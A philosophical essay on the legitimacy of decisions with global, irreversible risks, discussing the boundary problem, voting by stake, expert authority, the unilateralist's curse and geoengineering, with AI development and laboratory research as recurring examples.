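Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a term from a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) gives the conflict in Northern Ireland as an example. In 1998 the British and Irish governments put the peace agreement to separate votes in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, and did not ask voters in Great Britain. This choice of who could vote was probably sensible, but no electorate had made it.

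Democratic theories hold that power over people is legitimate if it comes from those same people. *On the Demos and its Kin* (Abizadeh 2012) argues that such theories cannot explain both what makes power legitimate and where a people's boundaries lie, because they take for granted the group they are supposed to define. *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin's reply to Abizadeh, describes a circle in which the outcome of a legitimate decision is also its precondition. Most countries avoid the problem by inheriting an electorate from old wars and treaties, but humanity as a whole has no inherited electorate.

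### Affected or subjected

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the stratosphere, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Under the principle, people in the countries with worse storms should have a say even if every American approved.

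Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who is bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. Its defenders reason that a law backed by threats overrides a person's will, so the people who must obey it should help make it. The principle can also entitle people outside a country to a say in its decisions. Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce foreigners who might want to enter. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or for counterfeiting the state's currency.

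The principles give different answers when a decision harms people without giving them orders. Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* discusses a state that allows nuclear power stations close to its border. The state gives its neighbours no orders, but the power stations could affect their lives far more than a seat-belt law would. Similarly, a farmer whose rains fail because another country cooled the stratosphere is affected by that decision, but no rule binds her. The same is true of someone who catches a virus that escaped from a foreign laboratory.

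When applied to METI, the all-subjected principle also has the odd consequence that forbidding a dangerous message would take wider agreement than sending one. Sending a message to another star imposes no rule on anyone, so the principle gives outsiders no say in whether to send it, but a worldwide ban on such messages would bind everyone who owns a transmitter, so all of them would be entitled to a say.

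The farmer would have her complaint about the drought even if she could never get near the aircraft used to cool the planet. A defender of the all-subjected principle could reply that a country cooling the planet this way subjects foreigners to its power, because it would have to threaten anyone who tried to shoot the aircraft down, but her complaint isn't about that threat. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle works best as a part of the all-affected principle. That seems right for risks to the whole planet, since being bound by a decision is only one way it can affect someone.

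### How far the all-affected principle reaches

In 2007 Goodin argued that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, "affected" must include everyone the decision might possibly affect. Who is actually affected depends on how people vote, so a rule that counted only actual effects couldn't settle who may vote until the vote was over. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends that narrower rule against his argument. But the rule is hard to apply to dangerous research. If an altered flu virus escaped and caused a pandemic, we could identify everyone who was entitled to a say in the experiment only after the pandemic ended.

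Almost anything might affect anyone, however, so the principle needs a threshold of probability and harm. The estimate of the risk then determines who gets a say. Fouchier's figures for the Rotterdam laboratory would put hardly anybody outside it above a sensible threshold, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's would put everyone on Earth above it. When experts disagree that much, it seems better to include too many people than too few, because consulting people unnecessarily wastes time, but consulting people after wrongly leaving them out can't undo an irreversible decision.

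Another worry is that the principle would make every decision global. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general one for inclusion, but recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and create a higher tier of government only for matters that cross borders, with a vote for everyone affected by those matters.

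Valentini narrows the principle further. It should cover only important interests, so somebody whose walk gets a few hundred metres longer when a street is closed is not entitled to a say on that basis. It should also cover only decisions that are suitable for a vote. In Nozick's example, a rejected suitor has a great deal at stake in whom the other person marries, but is not entitled to a say.

Some philosophers doubt that being affected gives anyone a right to take part. According to Fung and Gray, Valentini has since argued that decision-makers should nearly always consider the interests they affect, but that this does not determine who should decide. Fung and Gray also describe Anna Stilz's objection that outsiders with different values could undermine a community's ability to govern itself. Stilz's objection is a good reason not to let foreigners vote on American schools, but it is much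 less convincing when a community changes the foreigners' weather, because then the foreigners' self-government is under threat.

People can also have a say without a vote. Fung and Gray count the right to speak at a hearing as a say, along with rules that make officials examine how a decision affects outsiders. These are easier to arrange than a world election, but officials can still go ahead after hearing objections.

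### Equal votes or votes by stake

Giving everyone one vote may be unfair when some people have much more at stake than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision, meaning how much it affects their interests rather than how strongly they feel about it.

Suppose 1,000 people are voting on a cooling programme that would give most of them slightly better weather but ruin the harvest in one valley. The units in the table measure how much better or worse off the programme would make each person.

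| Group | People | Effect on each person | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 600 | 1 unit better | 600 for | 600 for |
| Coast | 300 | 2 units better | 300 for | 600 for |
| Valley | 100 | 15 units worse | 100 against | 1,500 against |

With equal votes, the programme passes by 900 to 100. With weighted votes, it fails by 1,500 to 1,200, and its total harm would have exceeded its total benefit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that whenever people vote for their own interests and the weights match their stakes, the option with the greater total benefit wins. The theorem also allows benefits to worse-off people to count for more. A vote is still necessary, because we may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on.

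The result depends heavily on who measures the stakes. If each person in the valley stood to lose 11 units instead of 15, the programme would pass. Goodin warns that people who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative, which is to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they like. People in the valley could then save their votes for the cooling programme. But this would not help in a body that decided only about cooling, because they would have no other decisions to save votes on.

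Gains count as stakes too, so the founder of an AI company who would make a fortune from a release might get an unusually heavy vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly answer this by defining stakes in terms of how well people's lives go, not money. An extra billion dollars probably does little for someone already rich.

A more serious problem is that weighted voting protects the valley only while the other groups are small. If the city had 1,000 people instead of 600, the programme would pass by 1,600 to 1,500 and the harvest would fail. If no number of slightly nicer summers could justify ruining a hundred farmers, the farmers need a right that others cannot outvote.

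For a risk of human extinction, people's possible losses are much closer to equal, since everyone could lose their life. Weighting votes by possible loss would then come fairly close to one person, one vote, but with the whole world voting.

### Is there a global people?

Critics of global democracy often say it is impossible without a global "demos", a people capable of governing itself. Valentini points out that "a people" can mean two things. It can mean everyone who ought to have a say, and in that sense a global people already exists for matters such as climate change. It can also mean a group with enough trust and shared principles to make decisions together and keep to them, which humanity is not yet. Valentini imagines a democratic world climate organisation voting that the United States must take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, a decision the United States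 would almost certainly refuse to follow.

Valentini concludes that global democracy would not work now but is still worth pursuing, because nobody has shown that it could never work. Citizens of large countries feel little solidarity with most of their compatriots, which weakens some critics' objection that global democracy would need a solidarity people cannot feel for the whole world. India and Canada are stable democracies despite deep internal differences, and members of the European Parliament vote mostly by party rather than nationality. *SETI and Democracy* notes that about 615 million people voted in India's 2019 election, so size alone may not make global democracy impossible either.

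This is a good defence of a long-term aim, but it does not help someone who wants humanity's permission to act this year. If the owner of a house cannot be found, the neighbours may perhaps put out a fire in it, but they do not acquire the right to sell it. Similarly, the lack of a global people does not give whoever has the transmitter or the aircraft the right to make the decision.

### People who do not exist yet

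Much of the harm from an irreversible action may fall on people who are not yet born. Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, argues that today's decisions govern them too, and compares a democracy that ignores them to one that is democratic only for a master race. The comparison is harsh, because a racist state could let the people it excludes vote, while people born in 2150 cannot vote today. But we can still take their interests into account.

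Theories that base legitimacy on actual consent fail here, because people who do not yet exist can neither agree nor refuse before the decision is made. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that each generation could agree to its own. That might work for a tax, but letting a law lapse would not bring back a species that had gone extinct under it. Emmelhainz also rejects theories that reduce legitimacy to a duty to obey. When a city cancels a bus route, its passengers have nothing to obey or disobey, yet they can reasonably ask whether the decision was legitimate. Future people will be in the same position regarding the climate we leave them.

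One proposal is to appoint trustees who vote on behalf of future people. If the trustees' votes were proportional to the number of people they represented, they would far outnumber everyone else's. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the next thousand years would bring 130 billion people, or about 16 for each person now alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead treat the whole electorate as the trustee, since most voters have some concern for future generations. But increasing every voter's power by the same proportion changes no result, and future people get only as much protection as voters choose to give them.

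A guardian for future generations has no votes but can investigate a decision and object to it. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can make recommendations but cannot block decisions. A guardian with a veto would be more effective, but the people it represented could never remove it for misjudging what they wanted.

A constitutional limit takes some decisions away from voters. Valentini accepts such limits at the international level for actions that would foreseeably deny people their fundamental rights. Limits require less guesswork about what future people will want, because we can fairly safely assume they will want food, safety and the chance to change course. Limits can also target irreversibility directly, for example by forbidding any cooling programme that cannot be stopped safely. But a rigid ban could hurt the people it was meant to protect if they turned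 out to need the cooling. Even so, for irreversible actions, limits seem more promising than trustees or guardians.

All of these proposals face the non-identity problem, a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A large decision changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. Someone born into a damaged world in 2200 may still have a life worth living. A better decision would not have improved that person's life, because somebody else would have been born instead, so it is hard to say whom the bad decision harmed.

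Emmelhainz replies that those who govern today have a duty to whoever comes to exist, and that a choice can be wrong without a victim. If I fire a gun at you and it jams, I have still acted wrongly. This example doesn't quite fit, since I was aiming at a particular person, but the idea of a duty to "whoever comes to exist" is sound. A school governor can reject an unsafe building on behalf of future pupils without knowing who they will be.

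This reply does not cover extinction. Emmelhainz finds it paradoxical to ask what we owe to people who would have existed if we had chosen differently, and if humanity went extinct, everyone who might have lived afterward would be such a person. The case against risking extinction must therefore rest on something else, such as the harm to the people who would live through it. McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide is based on that harm.

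### Can one people refuse for everyone?

Free, prior and informed consent gives Indigenous peoples a say as peoples and not only as individuals. The Saami Council could appeal to this standard over the balloon flight that Harvard planned from Kiruna in 2021. The standard's best-known source is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 after decades of campaigning. The Sámi had a large part in that campaign. *Dimming the midnight sun?* mentions, for example, that the World Council of Indigenous Peoples held its second conference in Kiruna in 1977.

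In *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, Cooper also cites a 1989 International Labour Organization convention. It binds only the states that ratify it, and Sweden had not done so when the Harvard team planned its flight. The UN declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states in that way.

The declaration forbids governments to relocate Indigenous peoples without their consent, and requires states to take effective measures against storing hazardous materials on Indigenous land without it. For other projects that affect Indigenous land, a state must consult the people concerned in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent, but the declaration does not specify what happens if they refuse. Cooper writes that consent may mean consultation, which easily becomes a formality, or it may mean that the state hands over part of the power to decide. In 2009 James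 Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position. He argued that the declaration gives no general veto, but that a project with a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land should normally not go ahead without their consent.

Cooper cites the Storheia wind farm in Norway as a failure. It was built despite objections about its effect on reindeer herding. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licence violated the herders' rights, but the turbines were already running. The case is a good argument for obtaining consent before construction begins.

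A people's veto over what happens on their own land is fairly easy to justify. It is part of self-government, and governments took a great deal of Indigenous land by making decisions without including the people who lived there. A small people will also lose almost any vote, even one that gives more weight to people with more at stake, if enough others stand to gain a little. If losing would end their way of life, a veto may be the only reliable protection.

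Extending the veto to a project that affects the whole planet is much harder. Cooling the Earth would affect the land of all the Indigenous peoples in the world, about 5,000 by the UN's count, and any one of them could stop it. Many other people, such as poor farmers in Bangladesh, could lose just as much and would have no veto. A veto also protects people only from action. Pacific islanders who expect to lose their homes to the rising sea might want the cooling for much the same reasons that Sámi herders refuse it.

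Anaya's strong presumption seems a better model for such cases. A project that would do a people serious and lasting harm would not go ahead unless its supporters showed that stopping it would deprive others of something just as basic. Somebody would still have to judge whether they had shown this.

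## Does knowing best give anyone the right to decide?

An expert who understands a risk may still have no right to impose it. Experts do seem the obvious people to judge whether a project's benefits are important enough to override a refusal, since they usually understand the dangers better than voters do. In the 2019 survey about answering a message from space, more British adults chose a team of scientists than any other method.

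### Raz's case for following experts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. Experts who want to decide for other people need practical authority.

The best argument that knowing best can give someone the right to decide comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* and earlier work. Raz calls his theory the service conception because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people under them. On this view, a directive binds you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following it than by deciding for yourself. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of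 a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The members want a well-run club and the board knows more about running one, so the members do better to follow its rule than to decide case by case.

On Raz's view, the rule replaces the members' own reasons about the toys instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose a weather forecaster is right 95% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. If you overrule her whenever you disagree, you will still be right only 70% of the time. To benefit from her skill, you have to follow her even when you think she is wrong.

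Raz adds that an authority should act mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. The matter must also be one where acting well is more important than deciding for yourself, which probably excludes choosing a spouse. And people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that the authority meets these conditions. Raz doesn't require an election or anybody's consent, so under his theory a very good laboratory could in principle have authority over people who never chose it.

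A laboratory's safety officer easily passes the test with the laboratory's own technicians. They want to avoid infection, the officer knows how, and they can look up the accident record. The laboratory would find it much harder to pass with the public. It doesn't give the public orders, but it needs people to leave its experiment alone, so it would have to show that they protect themselves better by leaving the decision to the laboratory than by helping to make it.

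The laboratory also has reasons that the public does not share, such as publications, patents and the next grant. An AI company has shareholders to satisfy and rivals to beat. Raz lets an authority pursue some purposes of its own, but it must put its subjects' reasons first, and it is hard to be confident that either the laboratory or the company does.

Even an honest and unselfish laboratory would struggle to prove that it knew best. A forecaster makes a prediction every day, so anyone can count her mistakes. Nobody has a comparable record for pandemics that start in laboratories. The two estimates for Rotterdam differed by a factor of about 40 million. AI companies that claim to be more careful than their rivals have the same problem, because outsiders see little of the evidence. For Raz, a body does not have authority if nobody can check that its judgement is superior, even if it is.

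People seem to have good reason to decide for themselves, even if they decide badly, whether to accept a small chance of extinction in return for great benefits. Placani argues that we may have no way to compare the value of deciding for ourselves with the value of a better decision. If so, even someone who knew exactly how safe the laboratory was could not check that condition.

Some critics think a ruler needs a special bond with the people it rules, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. Neither consent nor a shared community links a virologist in Rotterdam to a farmer in Niger. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that better results would justify only a habit of obeying, which people may break when they have good reason, not a duty to set aside their own reasons. People with only that habit could still object when an expert proposed to risk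 everyone's life.

### Why being right may not be enough

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do. Denying this would be awkward because, as *Authority and Expertise* points out, we criticise politicians and choose between candidates as though some had better judgement. But Estlund thinks it is a fallacy to infer authority from expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, knows more than the patient but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent.

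Estlund proposes that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view is disqualified if it is, for example, crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to political equality does not count. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Even if the Pope knew God's will, governments could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Similarly, a computer scientist who thinks an AI company's safety tests are worthless may be wrong, but is neither crazy nor vicious, so the company cannot base its authority on those tests.

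Estlund argues that some authorities can pass this test, even though somebody sensible will object to almost anything. He gives the example of a jury. If a properly run trial acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still may not punish him themselves. The verdict binds them partly because trials tend to get the right answer, and people who disagree about nearly everything else can accept that they do. Tossing a coin would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would think they had to respect the result. Estlund argues that democracy similarly has authority because it does better than chance and is the most accurate method that all qualified points of view could accept.

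Estlund also argues that people can be bound without having agreed, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. An AI company might invoke this argument and say that it would be wrong to refuse a technology that would cure so many diseases. But Estlund defends the idea for authority, not for "invasive actions". Exposing people to a deadly risk seems more like operating on them against their will than asking them to obey a court.

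Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, starts from people's equal standing. People disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to judge in favour of their own interests. He concludes, according to a review of his book *The Constitution of Equality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that each citizen has a fundamental interest in "being able to see that he is being treated as an equal". An equal say in decisions lets everyone see this, but rule by experts does not, even if the experts are kind and competent. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that the same principle limits democracy, so a majority may not vote away a minority's basic rights. However, the argument concerns members of one political society, and it is unclear how far it extends to humanity, which does not yet have common institutions.

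Defenders of expert rule reply that people with equal rights can still differ in judgement. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), a philosophy blog, accepts that governments should weigh everyone's interests equally, but argues that it is not unjust to say some people understand politics better. It adds that if everyone is biased, we should compare institutions and choose whichever works best. Some defenders would keep elections but give better-informed citizens extra votes.

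This is a good reply when we can compare how well different institutions decide. If independent central banks control inflation better than politicians do, that is a strong reason to let them set interest rates. But nobody can make that comparison for decisions about whether to cool the planet or send messages to other stars, because there have been too few of them and most of the results are unknown. Peter argues more broadly, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. Democracy has no record on these decisions either, but if neither side can show that its method gives better results, equal standing is a good reason to prefer giving everyone a say.

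### The choices inside a risk estimate

Experts often have to make a value judgement before they can state a risk. This complicates the natural compromise of letting experts establish the facts and letting the public decide what to do about them. Under that compromise, experts would work out factual matters such as how easily a virus spreads between ferrets, and the public would settle questions of value such as how much danger a vaccine is worth.

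American laboratories reported no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work. An official might ask how high the true infection rate could still be. If it were 1 in 2,900 per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections would be about 50%. At 1 in 680 the chance would be 5%, and at 1 in 440 it would be 1%. A scientist who wants 95% confidence of not understating the danger should therefore report an upper limit of 1 in 680, while one who wants 99% confidence should report 1 in 440.

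The scientist has to choose which limit to report, because the data do not settle it. Too high a figure might stop useful research, and too low a figure might let a dangerous experiment go ahead, so the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If the official sees only the final number, the scientist has already decided how much risk of a mistake other people should bear. Scientists can largely avoid this by reporting the whole range and leaving the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

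Poor estimates are another problem. Beard (2020) reviewed methods for estimating the risk of human extinction and similar disasters, and found that researchers and campaigners often cite figures from poorly applied methods when better ones exist.

### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the people who study such disasters have built an unusual set of values into the subject, which the paper calls the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will turn us into something better than human, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and the belief that the far future matters more than almost anything else. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second view. Cremer and Kemp add that most of the field is based in Oxford,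 Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors pay for much of it.

These values affect what counts as a disaster. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of "existential risk" covers threats of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development, which includes never reaching the highest possible level of technology. Suppose a technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise take us to that level, but if we never built it, we would live in peace and equality for a billion years. By this definition, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% if we build the technology and 100% if we don't. Anyone trying to minimise "existential risk" would build it, although many people would consider a billion good years a triumph.

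The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people don't need unusual values to fear extinction. A parent who has never heard of these theories has good reason to worry about an escaped virus. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that an unrepresentative view is not necessarily wrong. The field's narrowness is therefore a poor reason to ignore its warnings.

The reply is weaker when researchers recommend what to do, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that the police could stop anyone about to use a technology capable of destroying civilisation. Some people would find that reasonable for the sake of survival, and others would find it unbearable. Expertise in pandemics or AI does not show which of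 them is right. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine such recommendations before anyone adopts them.

### When any one of ten can act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that letting each expert decide alone would be dangerous even if they all had ordinary values, cared only about the common good and were nearly always right. The paper compares the problem to an auction. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

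In their model, several actors can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it good. Then each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *N* actors and their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

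*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten actors each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the most mistaken one decides for everybody. With twenty actors, the chance rises to 88%. Each actor's chance of error would have to fall to about 1% to bring the chance for a group of ten down to 10%. So it helps little if one company is more careful than the others.

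Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If ten actors can each block a good action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is again a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. If about 5,000 Indigenous peoples each had a veto over cooling the planet, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opposing a programme that would benefit everyone, the chance that at least one would block it would be over 99%.

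The two mistakes are equally likely in this example, but wrongly taking an action is more serious than wrongly blocking it. Supporters of a blocked action can usually propose it again, while nobody can take back a published method or a message sent into space. This is a reason to make irreversible actions easier to block than to start, though not to give everybody a veto.

### Deferring to the group

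Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and several ways to follow it. The principle is that people in this position who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act or block something alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards either.

The actors can share and discuss their evidence, unless sharing it would itself be the dangerous act. If they cannot talk, each can consider what it would imply if it were the only one in favour, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the model, an actor deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but when there are four actors, each should act only if its estimate is at least as large as a typical error.

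The actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. The slogan for this approach is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest actor decides would remove the bias, though it would be hard to persuade anyone to adopt it.

Raz's test supports this kind of deference. Ten well-meaning laboratories would serve their own aims better by following a joint decision than by each acting on its own judgement, so the group could have authority over each of them. But this would not give the group authority over people outside the laboratories.

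It also matters who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act could be skewed, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have built the means to do it. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who had decided that nobody should build the kind of models those companies make. Bostrom and colleagues add that perhaps everyone affected should vote, on moral grounds.

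One apparent objection is that many people who defied the majority turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The objection is also weaker for actions that could cause extinction than for leaks, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

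The calculation so far assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. In practice they may read the same papers and trust the same faulty test. In the table, each of the ten actors again has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful action, but how often they all make the same mistake varies. A majority means at least six.

| Source of the errors | Chance that at least one actor approves | Chance that a majority approves |
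|---|---|---|
| All independent | 65% | About 1 in 6,800 |
| 5% chance that all are wrong together, other errors independent | 45% | 5% |
| All errors shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten actors who think alike are in effect fewer than ten independent ones. But they also make a majority vote a much less useful safeguard. A vote almost never approves the harmful action when errors are independent, but it is no safer than letting one actor decide when all the errors are shared.

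The leading AI companies use similar methods and face similar commercial pressure, so they probably share many errors. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better than like-minded groups whose members were individually more accurate. Outsiders will usually know less about AI, but they are useful judges if they make different mistakes.

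## May anyone act alone when waiting is also dangerous?

Anyone who defers to a group has to wait for its decision, and people can die in the meantime. The planet keeps warming while governments argue about cooling it. A natural flu virus may start spreading among people, before anyone has a vaccine, while reviewers are still considering an experiment on it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If very advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year it was delayed.

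Waiting until everyone agrees is therefore also a decision that affects everyone. It favours those who are content with things as they are, because they only have to keep saying no. A rich country with a cool climate could block action for decades with little harm to itself, while the delay would harm people in Karachi much more.

### Does refusing need as much authority as permitting?

The best reason to ask less of people who refuse is that they do not create the danger. If a laboratory declines to make a new virus, everyone else is in the same position as if the laboratory had never existed. If it makes the virus and the virus escapes, the people who fall ill can say the laboratory harmed them. Most people think the right not to be harmed is stronger than a claim to be rescued, especially when the rescue would endanger somebody else.

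However, stopping other people from acting is different from declining to act oneself. A government that shot down another country's cooling aircraft during a deadly heatwave would be using force to keep people in danger. The countries that caused most of the warming also can't treat a warming planet as a neutral starting point, just as someone who poisoned a village's well can't claim to be doing nothing when they stop the villagers from digging another.

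Anyone may decline to act, but stopping others requires authority, just as acting does. It usually requires less authority than the action itself, because people can lift a ban later. That reason doesn't hold if the delay kills people, because lifting the ban can't reverse their deaths.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a cooling programme has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of irreversible harm, both compared with never starting it. A year of research would show which it would do. The delay would do 1 unit of harm if the programme is good and none if it is bad.

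| Choice | If the programme is good (70%) | If it is harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Wait, then start only if it is good | +9 | 0 | +6.3 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting now is a mistake even though its expected value is positive, because waiting avoids the bad outcome and loses little of the benefit. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. Starting now would be better only if the delay reduced the benefit by more than about 8.6 of its 10 units, since 0.7 × (10 − 8.6) is about 1, the expected value of starting now. Businesses face the same problem, and according to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), they should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment.

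The example favours waiting because it assumes that research is certain to settle the question. Suppose instead that research succeeds with probability *q*, and that otherwise the government starts the programme anyway after a year. Waiting is then worth 6.3*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 only if *q* is above about 12%. Research can therefore justify a year's delay even if it will probably fail.

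The example also assumes that the programme will still be possible in a year. Even if it might not be, waiting would remain the better choice until the chance of being too late to do any good reached about 84%. The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. If one country gets the 10 units of good and another would suffer the 20 units of harm, a positive total does not show that the second country has to accept the gamble.

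Waiting also has to leave a real decision for later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a delay counts as an option only if somebody has a credible right to act afterwards and a meaningful choice about whether to. A moratorium with no research, no end date and nobody responsible for reviewing it fails that test. A small trial can be better than either waiting or committing because it requires little and people learn something from it, which was the argument for SCoPEx.

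Option value helps answer an old objection to the precautionary principle. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions forbid anything that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. Sunstein argues that a strict version forbids everything, including doing nothing. For example, cooling the planet might disrupt the monsoon, and not cooling it might let heat kill millions, so a strict version rules out both.

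That seems right about the strict version. A more useful principle would be to choose whichever course leaves more room to correct a mistake. This usually means waiting, but not always, because waiting can also be irreversible, for example if an ice sheet would collapse in the meantime.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, comparing its development to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence stops ageing. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. But this model only compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the danger over time, the best plan is often to wait, though usually for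 less than ten years.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for racing ahead with AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the paper takes only one moral standpoint, which counts the interests of people already alive, and is not a complete view. Even from that standpoint, the paper's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. Its model may show how long people should want to wait, but it does not establish who may take the risk on behalf of all eight billion of them.

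### A country that could cool the planet alone

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, summers have become so hot and humid that healthy people can die outdoors within hours. The next heatwave may kill hundreds of thousands. The country has the money and aircraft to cool the planet, and other governments have failed for years to agree on anything. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of geoengineering, reports that particles in the stratosphere could start to lower average temperatures within months. But climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more rain or less.

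The country might plead necessity. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin, and international law has a similar rule for states. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously damage an essential interest of others. The country might meet the first condition if shelters, air conditioning and evacuation could not save its people, but it would fail the second if the cooling cut off the rains that people elsewhere need to grow food.

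The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith's *Who May Geoengineer* (2021) raises much the same objection in the case of "Oceania", an imaginary island state that cools the planet to escape the rising sea. The hiker damages only property, but cooling endangers interests as important as those it protects. People sometimes accept a graver harm when the victim would have died anyway, as when surgeons separate conjoined twins to save one of them, but some of the people killed by the cooling would otherwise have lived. Even if cooling helped far more people than it hurt, most of those it helped would live outside Oceania, so Oceania would be violating some foreigners' basic rights for the sake of other foreigners.

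Smith thinks self-defence doesn't justify acting alone either. Some of the emissions that threaten Oceania come from people escaping extreme poverty, who are hardly aggressors. Oceania also couldn't direct the harm from cooling the climate at the worst polluters, as an army can direct its attack at an invader. The disrupted rains would probably hurt Africa and Asia most. Smith compares Oceania to someone who escapes a murderous gangster by tricking him into attacking a neighbour.

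A plea of necessity lasts only as long as the danger, while a large cooling programme might have to continue for decades to avoid termination shock. One terrible summer might justify starting the programme, but that would not determine who should control it twenty years later.

### Is a justified act wrong without authority?

Even if the programme passed every other test, saving many lives and spreading the remaining risks fairly, the country would still lack authority over everyone else. Philosophers of war have argued about whether this matters, because just war theory traditionally requires a "legitimate authority" to wage a war.

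Parry distinguishes two versions of that requirement. Under the restrictive version, a war is wrong if the wrong sort of body fights it, even for a good cause. Under the permissive version, people who fight for the right sort of body may do things that would otherwise be wrong. McMahan, Fabre and Frowe reject both because they think the same moral rules apply to war and private violence.

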